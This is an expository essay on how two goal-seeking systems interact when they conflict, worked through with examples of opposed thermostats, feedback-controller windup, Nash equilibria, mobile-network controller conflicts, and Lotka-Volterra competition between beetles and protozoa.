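# What happens to the goals of two optimizing systems when they collide

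## Goals, optimizing systems and the possible outcomes of a collision

Some systems reach the same end state from many starting points and return to it when disturbed. A thermostat wired to a heater warms a cold room to the temperature on its dial, and does so again after someone opens a window. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing. One such system alone is fairly easy to predict. It is harder to predict what happens when two of them act on each other, a problem that arises in control engineering, ecology, game theory and AI research.

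Two thermostats control the same room on a mild day. One runs a heater whenever the air is below 23°C, and the other runs an air conditioner whenever it is above 19°C, so both machines run between those temperatures. If the heater is more powerful, the room warms to 23°C and hovers there, and the air conditioner never switches off. If the air conditioner is more powerful, the room hovers at 19°C and the heater never switches off. If the controllers instead make their machines work harder the further the room is from their settings, the temperature settles between 19°C and 23°C, at a point that depends on each controller's gain (how strongly it acts for each degree of error).

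A heater set to 23 degrees and an air conditioner set to 19 will work against each other in the same room. This fault occurs in real buildings, and an energy code from National Research Council Canada includes a rule meant to make it less likely that controls call for heating and cooling of the same space at once, because doing so wastes energy. Swapping the two settings removes the conflict. The heater then runs only below 19, the air conditioner runs only above 23, and any temperature in between meets both goals. Since the machines and the two numbers are the same in both cases, predicting how the pair will behave also requires knowing which machine has which setting.

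### What counts as an optimizing system

*The ground of optimization*, an online essay by Alex Flint (2020), gives a workable definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of states from any starting point in a larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The small set is its target set, and the larger set is its basin of attraction. The system includes everything involved, so for a thermostat it is the dial, the heater and the air in the room together, with no separate "optimizer" acting on the rest from outside.

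Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate, x, and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2). From x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising to 1.41421. If someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites x with 3, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or return nonsense after that kind of interference.

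Flint allows any number as the starting estimate, but this code doesn't reach the square root of two from every number. An estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. An estimate of 30 jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and keeps diverging. But both cases illustrate a point Flint makes elsewhere in the essay, that every basin has an edge and that a system pushed over it "dies", meaning it no longer goes where it used to.

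A tree fits the definition too. Its target set contains every arrangement of a full-grown tree, so if someone cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing and reaches a different arrangement in the set. Even a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. Billiard balls rolling on a table don't fit, because if someone moves one ball mid-roll, they come to rest in a different arrangement and nothing brings them back to the old one.

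Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties, and all of them matter when a rival turns up.

A system's robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances it can absorb. If a rival pushes with less force than the system can absorb, the system moves but recovers when the pushing stops.

Duality is how cleanly a system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. A robot carrying a vase divides cleanly. A good robot will go around a barrier placed in the vase's way, but cutting one wire inside the robot stops everything. A rival that fights over the vase will therefore meet resistance, while one that can reach the wiring may stop the robot almost immediately. A tree has no equivalent weak point, since no single part of it does the growing.

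A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target set and leave it working just as well. A thermostat is extremely retargetable, since turning its dial changes the target temperature. Changing a few memory cells makes the robot move the vase to another corner of the room. Getting a tree to grow leaves of another shape, however, would require editing the genes in all of its cells at once. The more retargetable a system is, the more likely a collision is to leave it working towards a new target.

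### Objections to the definition

One of the two main complaints in a reader's long review of Flint's essay is that its definition is not new. Mathematicians already call a set of states that a system approaches from nearby and then stays in an attractor. The reviewer argues that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction cannot stop it from reaching the target. Flint concedes most of this and describes the two ideas as very close. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) goes further and argues that a goal is an attractor, provided that the system is far from equilibrium.

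That proviso answers an older puzzle. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau compares a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest. The woodpecker clearly has a goal and the pendulum doesn't, but both end up in a predictable state, so a theory based on end states has trouble distinguishing them. Heylighen's condition would exclude the pendulum. Flint's definition includes it, along with one of Flint's own examples, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

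The reviewer also objects to leaving learning out of the definition of an agent. On this view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds to an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and it has to learn to do that. Without this requirement, the category would also include pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum, which have little in common as dangers. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws the line in a slightly different place, at anticipation. On its account, a system can compensate for disturbances and return to its attractor but still not be an agent in the strong sense, because nothing inside it anticipates future events.

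The complaint about attractors does no harm to the study of collisions. If anything it helps, because it brings in a body of mathematics. A magnet can drag a pendulum away from its resting point, and we can ask where the pendulum ends up without believing that it has aims. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, also counts attractors as optimizers, but calls them boring and treats agents as the interesting class.

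The objection about learning is more serious. A ball reacts to the hundredth push exactly as it did to the first, but a system that learns may not, so a record of how it behaved alone is weaker evidence of how it will behave against a rival. Forecasts based on solo behaviour should work best for systems that don't learn, such as thermostats, and worst for the systems people worry about most.

On a more sceptical view, goals are a matter of description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

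We can predict how a device will behave without settling whether it "really" has a goal, though it is reasonable to doubt that it does. If a heater is stuck at constant power in a draughty room, the temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out, and it returns there after someone opens and shuts a window. By Flint's definition, the stuck heater and its room are an optimizing system. But if the weather turns colder or another device starts cooling the room, a working thermostat runs its heater for longer, while the stuck heater's output stays the same, and anyone can measure that difference.

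An observer still has to choose which variables to watch. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby defines a system as a list of variables that somebody has picked. He gives the example of a pendulum described by its angle alone. Its behavior seems contradictory, because from 10 degrees it swings to −24 degrees a quarter of a second later on one occasion, and to 3 degrees on another. Adding its speed to the list removes the contradiction. A different list may reveal a different target set, but once the list is fixed, the observer can find out where the system goes by watching it.

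### Three questions behind one thermometer reading

If each thermostat has a heat pump, either one can warm or cool the room. The warm unit is set to 23 degrees and the cool unit to 19. It is 30 degrees outside. After an hour, the room is at 19 degrees.

At least three different histories could lead to that reading. The cool unit may be stronger, with the warm unit running at full power against it. Somebody may have turned the warm unit's dial down to 19. Or the warm unit may have burnt out. The joint system, meaning both units and the room taken together, ends in the same state each time, even though something different has happened to the warm unit.

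Three questions need separate answers: where the joint state ends up, whether either system's held goal changes, and which systems still exist at the end. A system's held goal is whatever it would steer towards if the other system were gone. People often conflate these questions when they say that one system "wins".

Ashby separates the first two. A machine can change from one state to another under its own rules, or the rules themselves can change, as when someone moves a lever. He insists that this distinction "must on no account be slighted". With a thermostat, a drop in temperature is a change of state, while turning the dial changes the rules.

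A thermostat can reach its target and still fail to persist, since it can hold a room at 19 degrees all summer and wear itself out doing so. For living things, reaching the target and persisting may be nearly the same. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) applied Heylighen's account to moving patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which simple local rules produce creature-like shapes. The attractor there is the pattern's own body plan, so the pattern's goal, if it has one, is perhaps just to keep existing as that pattern. A Lenia creature that leaves its basin of attraction therefore misses its target and ceases to exist at the same time.

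### Five outcomes

The natural way to define the outcomes is to compare the attractors of the joint system with the two original target sets.

- Domination: the joint system settles in one system's target set and outside the other's. The room stays at 19.
- Coexistence: both systems persist, and each reaches its target in part. The room sits at 21 with both units running.
- Merger: the two come to act as one system, with a single target drawn from both. An electrician wires both units to one controller set to 21.
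- Mutual disruption: runaway, endless motion or breakdown keeps both systems away from their targets. The two units work so hard against each other that they blow the fuse, and the room drifts up to 30.
- Emergent target: the joint system returns, after disturbance, to a state that neither system was aiming for. Air passing through the cool unit loses water on the cold coil, the warm unit heats it up again, and the room becomes very dry. If someone boils a kettle, the room dries out again. Neither unit has a humidity sensor.

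Swapping the settings gives the easy case, in which the target sets overlap. If each system stops acting once it is inside its own target set, both are at rest in any state in the overlap. But two systems that overshoot can miss the overlap.

These labels can overlap. A room held at 21 by two opposed units is an example of coexistence, because each unit has pulled the temperature part of the way, but 21 is also a stable state that neither unit was aiming for. Saying that a goal is met "in part" also requires a scale for how close a state is to the target. Flint's target set doesn't provide one, because a state is either inside the set or outside it. The reviewer also objected to this, and preferred a utility function that grades every state. The scale is obvious for thermostats but has to be chosen for a pair of trees.

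Ashby showed that when two parts, A and B, affect each other, the whole is at equilibrium if and only if A is at equilibrium in the conditions that B provides, and B is at equilibrium in the conditions that A provides. This is because when the whole is unchanging, so is each part, and so is whatever each part receives from the other. Ashby describes this as a power of veto, because the whole cannot stay in a state that one of its parts would leave. We therefore can't infer from a standstill that either system has reached its goal. Both units are at equilibrium at 21 degrees, each in the conditions created by the other's pushing.

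An equilibrium may not last. A cone balanced on its point is at equilibrium, but a slight disturbance will topple it. Ashby's test is to move a system from its equilibrium state a by some disturbance D, apply the system's rule of change T repeatedly, and see whether it returns to a, meaning that TⁿD(a) tends to a as n grows. A pencil standing on its flat end survives a tilt of one degree but perhaps not one of five, so anyone who calls a joint state stable should specify which disturbances it can recover from.

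Verbal reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. Ashby gives an example with two variables, in which each new x is half the old y and each new y is half the old x. From (10, 10), the pair goes to (5, 5), then (2.5, 2.5), and keeps shrinking toward zero. Described in words, this system sounds like a vicious circle, because raising either variable raises the other. If each new value is instead double the other variable's old value, the pair does grow without limit.

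### Switching one system off

A thermometer reading of 21 could come from a truce between opposed units or from a merger. Switching one unit off shows which it is, but watching the thermometer for longer does not. In a truce, the room moves to the remaining unit's target, so turning off the cool unit raises the temperature to 23. In a merger, the two heat pumps share a controller and a target, so if one is turned off, the other keeps the room at 21, or as close to it as half the power allows.

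The same test, with the cool unit switched off, distinguishes the three possible histories behind the reading of 19. If the warm unit was only outmatched, it takes the room to 23. If its dial was turned down, it holds the room at 19. If it has burnt out, the room drifts to 30.

The test has weaknesses, mostly to do with basins. Suppose a rival program had pushed the square-root program's estimate out to 30 before someone removed the rival. The estimate would explode, and a careless observer might conclude that the program's aim had changed, even though its code was the same. A system that learns may also keep habits from the conflict long after it ends. Sometimes the experimenter can't turn off a rival with a single switch. In a list of numbers whose elements follow two different sorting rules, for example, the experimenter has to disable every element of one type.

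The test's result also depends on how the two systems interact. Thermostats interact through a shared variable, the temperature, and each one's action affects the other as an ordinary disturbance. Two trees in a small clearing compete for a shared resource without pushing on each other. Light that falls on one leaf doesn't reach the leaf below, and removing one tree leaves more for the other. Systems can also damage each other's machinery, which directly affects which of them persist. They can also communicate, and a message that resets a dial changes a held goal with almost no force. This works best on the systems that Flint would call retargetable. One pair may interact in several of these ways at once, as the two heat pumps do by sharing both a room and a fuse.

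### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Game theory offers another approach to the same problem. Osborne's textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over all combinations of actions. Numbers called payoffs usually represent these preferences. Here, a payoff is whatever determines how well a system actually does, which may differ from what the system tries to maximize.

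Suppose that two tenants share the room and split the electricity bill. Tenant A likes it warm and tenant B likes it cool. Each can choose a mild setting or an extreme one. If both choose mild, the room sits at 21 and the bill is small. If only one goes to an extreme, the room goes that tenant's way. If both do, the room is back at 21 and the bill is enormous. With invented numbers, A's payoff first in each cell:

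| | B chooses mild | B chooses extreme |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses mild | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A chooses extreme | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The only one here is for both tenants to choose extreme, since either would drop from 2 to 1 by switching to mild alone. In every other cell, at least one tenant would gain by switching, even in the top left, where both are better off than at the equilibrium. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in Osborne's chapter, applied to heat pumps. A tenant who watches only the thermometer and never opens the bill still receives these payoffs, because the tenant is still billed.

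The definition of a Nash equilibrium looks a lot like Ashby's condition, since in both cases each part stays put given what the other is doing. But Nash's definition requires only that neither part could do better by changing its own choice. It doesn't describe how the parts actually move, so a Nash equilibrium need not be an attractor. Sometimes it is one. If each tenant, every evening, picks the best reply to the other's last setting, both reach their extreme settings after one evening and stay there.

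In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, but players who take turns switching to their best reply never reach it. If both start with heads, the player who wants a mismatch switches to tails and the other follows. The first player then switches back to heads, the other follows again, and the cycle repeats.

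A cleverer rule of adjustment fixes this for some games, but Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule can fix it for all of them. In a non-negligible set of games, no dynamics can converge to the set of even approximate Nash equilibria if the approximation has to be reasonably close. They call Nash equilibria "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long-term player behavior". Finding out where two adjusting players end up requires specifying how they adjust and then following the joint system to its attractors.

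## Two controllers acting on one variable

Two thermostats in one room are about the simplest example of a collision between optimizing systems, and we can work out how it ends. Each thermostat is a feedback controller, a type of system that engineers have described formally since the 1930s.

A feedback controller measures a quantity and compares it with a reference value, which for a thermostat is the number on the dial. The difference is the error. The controller's output, such as heat, pushes the quantity in whichever direction shrinks the error. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, write an equation for each step of this loop and solve them together. If we choose units so that the conversion factors equal 1, the quantity x settles at

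x = (G × r + D) / (1 + G)

where r is the reference, G is the gain, and D is the value x would have with the controller off. Suppose the dial reads 20 and the unheated room would sit at −10. A gain of 9 brings the room to 17, and a gain of 99 brings it to 19.7.

The gap never quite closes, because this kind of controller needs some error to produce any output. Other controllers keep adding to their output until the error reaches zero.

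### Better controllers, worse conflicts

William Powers originated perceptual control theory, which explains behavior by feedback loops inside the organism. His 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* describes what happens when two such loops meet, and New Savanna's *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes the main passages. Powers defines a conflict as an encounter between two control systems that act on the same quantity with different reference levels. They cannot both have zero error, so their outputs push in opposite directions. When two people arrive on opposite sides of a swinging door, each feels the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder, whereas two rocks that roll into each other just stop.

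Powers thought the worst part was that better control systems have more violent conflicts. An example with two units controlling the temperature of one room supports this. The room sits at 0 degrees with both units off, and each unit of output moves it by one degree. The warm unit has a reference of 24 and a gain of 10, and the cool unit has a reference of 18 and a gain of 30. With outputs proportional to error, the room settles at about 19.0, where the warm unit adds 50 and the cool unit subtracts 31. If both gains are ten times higher, the room settles less than half a degree higher, at about 19.5, but the warm unit adds 455 and the cool unit subtracts 435.

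High gain also makes conflict more likely. Powers and colleagues point out that the smaller the errors people try to eliminate, the smaller the difference in goals or perceptions that puts them in conflict. Two thermostats set half a degree apart will barely oppose each other if they tolerate large errors, but may run their equipment at full power if they are precise.

### Outputs that accumulate

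Accumulating controllers don't even reach a standoff. Call the two outputs u₁ and u₂, so that x = u₁ + u₂. Gain now means how fast an output grows for each degree of error:

du₁/dt = k₁(r₁ − x)

du₂/dt = k₂(r₂ − x)

Adding the two lines gives the rate of change of x:

dx/dt = k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ − (k₁ + k₂)x

The right-hand side is zero, and x stops moving, at

x = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

This is an average of the two references, weighted by gain. With the same numbers as before, it comes to (240 + 540)/40, or 19.5. The room is then 4.5 degrees below the warm unit's reference, so that unit's output grows by 10 × 4.5 = 45 per unit of time. It is 1.5 degrees above the cool unit's reference, so that unit's output falls by 30 × 1.5 = 45 per unit of time. The effects of these changes on the room cancel, so the temperature holds steady while the two outputs move apart at a constant rate.

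This isn't an equilibrium by Ashby's condition, because neither part is at rest. The electricity meter would show that, but anyone who watched only the thermometer would call it an equilibrium.

### What ends it

No machine has unlimited output. In *Powers of Perceptual Control*, Martin Taylor explains that such an escalation ends when one controller reaches its maximum, after which the other controls the variable as if it were acting alone.

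Suppose the cool unit can subtract at most 100 and the warm unit can add at most 200. If both outputs start at zero, the cool unit reaches its limit after about two and a half units of time and stays there. The room is still below the warm unit's target, so the warm unit's output keeps rising. The temperature climbs from 19.5 to that target, 24, and stops there with the warm unit at 124, even though the cool unit has three times the gain. If the limits are swapped, the room goes to 18.

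Let U₁ be the most that the warm unit can add and U₂ the most that the cool unit can subtract. If U₁ − U₂ is between 18 and 24, the room settles at that temperature, with both units at their limits. If it is above 24, the room settles at 24, and if it is below 18, the room settles at 18. The units' gains determine the temporary compromise but do not affect the final temperature.

The unit with the larger capacity does not always win. If the warm unit has a limit of 110 and the other has a limit of 100, the warm unit still loses because it uses part of its output to keep the room above the outdoor temperature. The surroundings help one unit or the other, and opening a window can also affect which one wins.

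The losing controller can also make it harder to interpret the test of switching one system off. After the warm unit has won, switching it off removes 124 units of heat at once. In this idealized room, the temperature falls to −100 before the cool unit recovers and brings it up to 18. A real room would dip far less, but an observer who read the thermometer too early could still misjudge the cool unit's held goal.

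Process engineers call a version of this windup. Control Global's *Ensuring the right controller is in charge* describes a furnace in which one controller regulates the temperature of a fluid, another protects the tubes from overheating, and a selector chooses between their signals. While the selector is using the second controller's signal, the fluid comes out too cool, at 417°F, and the first controller's signal climbs to 100% with no effect. When the original problem clears, the fluid's temperature rises past its setpoint, and firing stays too high until the accumulated signal has run back down.

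### What an outsider sees

Powers and his colleagues find out what a system controls by disturbing a variable and seeing whether something resists the change. When researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, the beavers piled mud on the speaker, which suggests that they control the noise.

Two controllers in conflict can fool this method. At a meeting of the Control Systems Group in 1993, Kent McClelland, who applied Powers's theory to social power, demonstrated what happens when an outsider pushes on the disputed variable. As Taylor reports it, the outsider finds what looks like one controller. Its gain is the sum of the two real gains, and its reference lies between the two real references in proportion to those gains. The algebra shows why:

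10(24 − x) + 30(18 − x) = 40(19.5 − x)

The left side is the combined response of two controllers, and the right side is the response of a single controller with a gain of 40 and a reference of 19.5. They are equal for every x, so pushing on the variable cannot distinguish them. This "virtual" controller lasts only as long as the escalation. Once the cool unit hits its limit, the response to the same pushes has a gain of 10 and a reference of 24.

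Taylor extends the idea to crowds with a thought experiment. Players stand around a large slippery table and slide pebbles at a puck, and each hit moves it slightly. Players throw less often when the puck is near their own target. A game manager gives some players one target and the rest another, and no player knows the others' targets. The puck drifts to the average of all the players' targets and jitters around that point, which may not be where any player wants it.

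Then an outsider, whom Taylor calls Dee, starts moving the puck around, but it keeps coming back. When she takes away the pebbles, it stays where she puts it, so the table isn't bowl-shaped. When she covers the table in fog, it also stays put, so the players must need to see it. Dee reasonably but wrongly concludes that there is a person, whom she names Con, who wants the puck in a particular place and is using the players to see and move it.

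The puck game differs from the two thermostats because a nudged puck stays where it was pushed. Its position accumulates the effect of the throws, so the players' throwing rates level off. If we put the thermostats' gains and references into a system of this kind, x still settles at 19.5, but the opposing pushes hold steady at 45. If the low-gain side can push with no more than 15, x settles at 18.5, close to the other side's reference but short of it. A limit on one side therefore shifts the compromise without giving the other side full control of x. The winner-takes-all outcome requires controllers that keep raising their output until the error is gone.

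### Whose goal is 19.5?

The room returns to 19.5 after a disturbance, though neither unit was aiming for that temperature. While the escalation lasts, 19.5 therefore fits the definition of an emergent target. It is less clear that anything has 19.5 as its goal.

Heylighen and Campbell (1995) report in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* that Powers's definition of control requires a reference level, a sensor, a comparator and an effector. Groups of people don't have these as groups, so on his view there are social systems but no social control systems, and the highest level of control governs an individual's actions. By the same definition, the two thermostats together are not a system that controls for 19.5, because no part of either one stores that number or compares the temperature with it.

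Powers (1993), in *On Kent McClelland's paper about social power*, an exchange of messages with McClelland, treats laws and customs as "contingencies" that do not themselves control anything, though they seem to steer people. A speed limit links an action to a consequence, and police officers maintain this link because they have accepted that way of doing their job. McClelland agreed, and added that the people in charge of an organization maintain such rules to control their own perceptions of social order.

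Heylighen and Campbell take a middle position. They think social organizations obey laws that cannot be reduced to the attributes of individuals, and they count any constraint as social control if it makes people act more for the benefit of their social system than they otherwise would. 19.5 doesn't meet even that looser standard, because it benefits nothing. *Social Control* (2021), a chapter in a guide to research on control systems, warns researchers not to mistake such "virtual controlled variables" for variables that a group actually controls.

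Taylor's reply is the best argument on the other side. A "perceptual signal" in a brain is itself a theorist's summary of many nerve firings, each rather like one thrown pebble, and no single nerve fibre has to carry it. Opposed muscles set the angle of a joint much as the two teams set the position of the puck. If Con is a fiction, the goals of individuals may be fictions of the same kind, but Taylor still considers them just as real.

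But as Taylor points out, the comparison with muscles is incomplete, because a person can move the joint by relaxing one set of muscles and tensing the other. A real Con could likewise have moved the puck by telling one team to speed up and the other to slow down. Nothing in the puck game or the room coordinates the two sides in this way. Treating 19.5 as a goal works well for predicting what happens after a push, but it gives the wrong answer when somebody switches off a unit or when a unit reaches its limit.

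### A measured case from mobile networks

Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) is a design for mobile networks that lets operators run control programs from different vendors side by side. These programs can easily have opposed objectives. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) ran two such programs on an emulated network with one base station and three users. The base station had 50 blocks of radio capacity to share out. One program removed blocks to save energy and the other added blocks to raise throughput, each three at a time.

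Each command in this system overwrites the one before, whereas heat adds up. The researchers therefore expected a program's influence to depend on how often it acts, so frequency replaces gain in the weighted average. They ran each program alone, recorded how often each allocation occurred, and averaged the two records with weights proportional to how often each program acts. If one program acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The average predicts how the network will divide its time between allocations, rather than a single point where it will settle.

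Each forecast's score was the largest gap between the predicted and measured cumulative distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. For throughput the gaps were between 0.08 and 0.17, but the two programs running alone differed by only 0.34, so a forecast lying between them had little room to be wrong. Block allocation was the harder test because the programs differed by 0.99. Its gaps were 0.21 when both programs acted every second, 0.29 when the throughput program was faster, and 0.45 when the energy saver was faster.

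Brach del Prever and colleagues trace that last miss to the energy saver's rules. The energy saver guarantees enough capacity to satisfy requests and moves in small steps, so the network seldom got down to the low allocations it reaches when the energy saver runs alone. The method assumes that programs seldom behave differently together than they do alone, as the energy saver did here, and the researchers expect the method to lose accuracy when programs react strongly to each other.

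A program's influence depends on when it sends commands as well as how often. If both programs send a command every second, but one always sends its command just after the other, the earlier program's commands are in force for only a moment and it has almost no influence. The researchers correct for this by weighting each program by how long its commands stay active.

### Ways out

The easiest remedy is to allow a wider range where tight control isn't needed. Data centres used to hold humidity within a few percentage points, and ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* describes the result, known in the trade as "CRAC fighting" (after computer room air conditioners). One unit measures the air as too humid, chills it to remove water, and then reheats it. A nearby unit measures the air as too dry, adds steam, and then has to cool the warmed air. This can happen even when both units have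 the same settings, because relative humidity varies with temperature and so differs from spot to spot. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) compares this to controlling a car's speed with the brake and the gas pedal at the same time.

Their report favours a dead band, a humidity range in which no unit acts. Industry guidelines once recommended 40 to 55% relative humidity and now allow a far wider range. If the band is wide enough, the two target sets overlap. ENERGY STAR also suggests switching off humidity control in most units, which leaves fewer controllers that can conflict.

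Where both goals do need precision, a second way to act may satisfy them both. Marken (1992), in *Conflict and Control*, treats conflict as a shortage of degrees of freedom. Let two controlled quantities, x and y, depend on two adjustable ones, h and v:

x = a₁h + b₁v

y = a₂h + b₂v

Adjusting h and v can produce any desired pair of values as long as the determinant, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, is not zero. If v has no effect on either quantity, the determinant is zero and h alone has to control both, as with the thermostats.

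Marken had a person steer a cursor with a mouse while disturbances pushed it about. Control got steadily worse as the determinant shrank, although Marken had expected any nonzero determinant to be good enough. A simulation of two independent controllers behaved almost exactly the same way. With no disturbances, both the person and the simulation found the target.

In a made-up example, x = h + 0.9v and y = 0.9h + v. The determinant is only 0.19, so raising y by 1 without changing x requires raising v by about 5.3 and lowering h by about 4.7. Without cross-effects, v would only have to rise by 1. If one accumulating controller adjusts h to correct x, and another with the same gain adjusts v to correct y, they remove this kind of error ten times more slowly than they would without the cross-effects. They eventually remove it if nothing else disturbs the system, but under continual disturbance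 some error always remains.

Marken noticed that two excellent controllers in near-conflict perform just like two bad ones, so an engineer who responds by raising the gain may be trying to fix the wrong problem.

If there is no second variable to use, something has to change the references. Powers and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to be both firm and accommodating. This gives contradictory instructions to the same lower-level behavior, which then satisfies neither aim. They argue that a lasting fix has to be made at the level that sets the contradictory goals, although people tend to focus on the level where the conflict appears.

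In data centres, a central control system can stop cooling units from working against each other, according to ENERGY STAR's *Use Sensors and Controls*. *On PI-control in Capacity-Limited Networks* (2024) studies many controllers that share a limited resource, with district heating as the example. Without coordination, the controllers settle where a weighted sum of their errors is smallest, which can still leave one building very cold. Adding light coordination to the part of each controller that prevents windup makes them settle where the largest single error is as small as possible.

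Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, use an arbiter to resolve conflicts between two mobile-network programs that both set the transmit power of one cell. One program requests less power to save energy, and the other requests more to improve coverage. The arbiter tests blends of the two requests on a simulated copy of the network, then picks one according to how much the operator cares about energy.

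The arbiter's performance then depends on how accurate its copy is. When the researchers introduced a 10-decibel error into the copy, an arbiter that relied on it fell short of the best possible setting by 11.19 on their measure of utility. The shortfall was 0.55 for another arbiter that continually checked the copy's predictions against the live network and, whenever the two differed too much, fell back on the best setting it had already seen work.

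## Domination and coexistence under competition for resources

Two populations that eat the same food compete by leaving less of it for each other. Biologists have studied this kind of competition since the 1920s, with equations and by putting pairs of species in jars and counting the survivors.

### A population's target

When food is limited, a population grows until births only just replace deaths. The number at which it levels off is its carrying capacity, K. The standard equation is

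dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of individuals and r is the growth rate per head when the population is small. If K is 100, a population of 5 grows to 100 and a population of 150 shrinks to 100. If a storm kills half the animals, their number climbs back to 100. This fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with 100 as the target and every number above zero as the basin of attraction.

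The population settles at 100 because each animal eats and breeds as much as it can, not because any of them is trying to reach that number. If r is 50% a year and hunters start killing animals at a steady 10% a year, the population settles at 80 and nothing brings it back to 100, as with the heater stuck at constant power.

A thermostat that loses is still on the wall and will go back to its old target if its rival breaks down, but a population that falls to zero is extinct, and removing its rival afterwards won't bring it back.

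### Two populations, four outcomes

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended the equation to two competing species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The new terms are the competition coefficients. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as one extra individual of species 1 would.

To find out how the competition ends, let one species settle at its carrying capacity and add a few individuals of the other. With species 2 at K₂ and species 1 very rare, the bracket in the first equation is 1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁. Species 1 can therefore grow from rarity if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. By the same reasoning, species 2 can grow from rarity if a₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Two yes-or-no answers give four outcomes. With K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 80:

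| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | Species 1 can invade | Species 2 can invade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | yes (40 < 100) | no (120 > 80) | species 1 alone, at 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | no (120 > 100) | yes (60 < 80) | species 2 alone, at 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | yes (40 < 100) | yes (60 < 80) | both persist, at about 86 and 29 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | no (120 > 100) | no (120 > 80) | the starting numbers decide |

In the second row, the species with the smaller carrying capacity wins, so we can't predict the winner from the size each population reaches on its own.

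The numbers in the third row come from setting both brackets to zero, which gives N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and 0.6N₁ + N₂ = 80, so N₁ = 60/0.7, or about 86, and N₂ = 20/0.7, or about 29. Each species stays below its own capacity, but together they number about 114, more than either could reach alone. Removing species 2 would let species 1 climb to 100, so the balance depends on both being present, as it does with the two opposed heat pumps.

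The equations in the fourth row also have a solution in which both species survive, with 25 of species 1 and 50 of species 2, but it is unstable. A slight excess of either species grows until the other is gone. If the two growth rates are equal, species 1 wins whenever it starts with more than half as many individuals as species 2, so it wins from 10 against 15 and loses from 10 against 25. If the growth rates differ, the boundary between the two basins is a curve, and a species can win because it breeds faster. In the other three rows, growth rates affect only how long the process takes.

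### Gause's protozoa and Park's beetles

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause tested these ideas on *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that he grew in tubes and fed bacteria. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each did well alone, but when he grew them together, *P. caudatum* died out. *P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* fed on bacteria in the liquid above. Results like these led to the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species living on exactly the same resources cannot stably coexist.

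When one resource limits both species, the ecologist David Tilman's R* rule predicts the winner from how each grows alone. The experimenter grows each species by itself and measures how much of the resource is left once its numbers level off. The species that leaves less should win, because it can survive at a resource level where the other starves. Many experiments with plankton agree with the rule, though biologists have tested it much less on larger organisms.

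Thomas Park and his students at the University of Chicago ran a long series of experiments on flour beetles, mostly *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*. Both species live in flour and eat it, and one nearly always eliminated the other. *T. castaneum* won in a hot, moist climate, and *T. confusum* won in a cool, dry one. In intermediate climates, either species could win, even in jars with the same set-up.

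According to *Causal explanation in laboratory ecology* (1988), this research moved in four stages from contests that the same species always won to contests in which the winner varied. Park's group also varied the food, the starting numbers and the presence of parasites.

Lotka and Volterra's equations contain no chance, so identical jars should all give the same result. Real beetles die or lay eggs at random moments, and near the boundary between two basins a few early deaths may be enough to change the winner. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) estimated the effect of chance by fitting a model of Park's two species to data from 784 small cultures. In the model, either species can exclude the other, depending on the starting numbers. A version without chance still predicts the winner correctly 94% of the time across a range of reasonable starting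 conditions. The cultures ran for only one generation, so the long-run winners come from the model rather than from the jars. Starting conditions also mattered in other flour-beetle experiments, where the species with a two-week head start ended up with the larger population.

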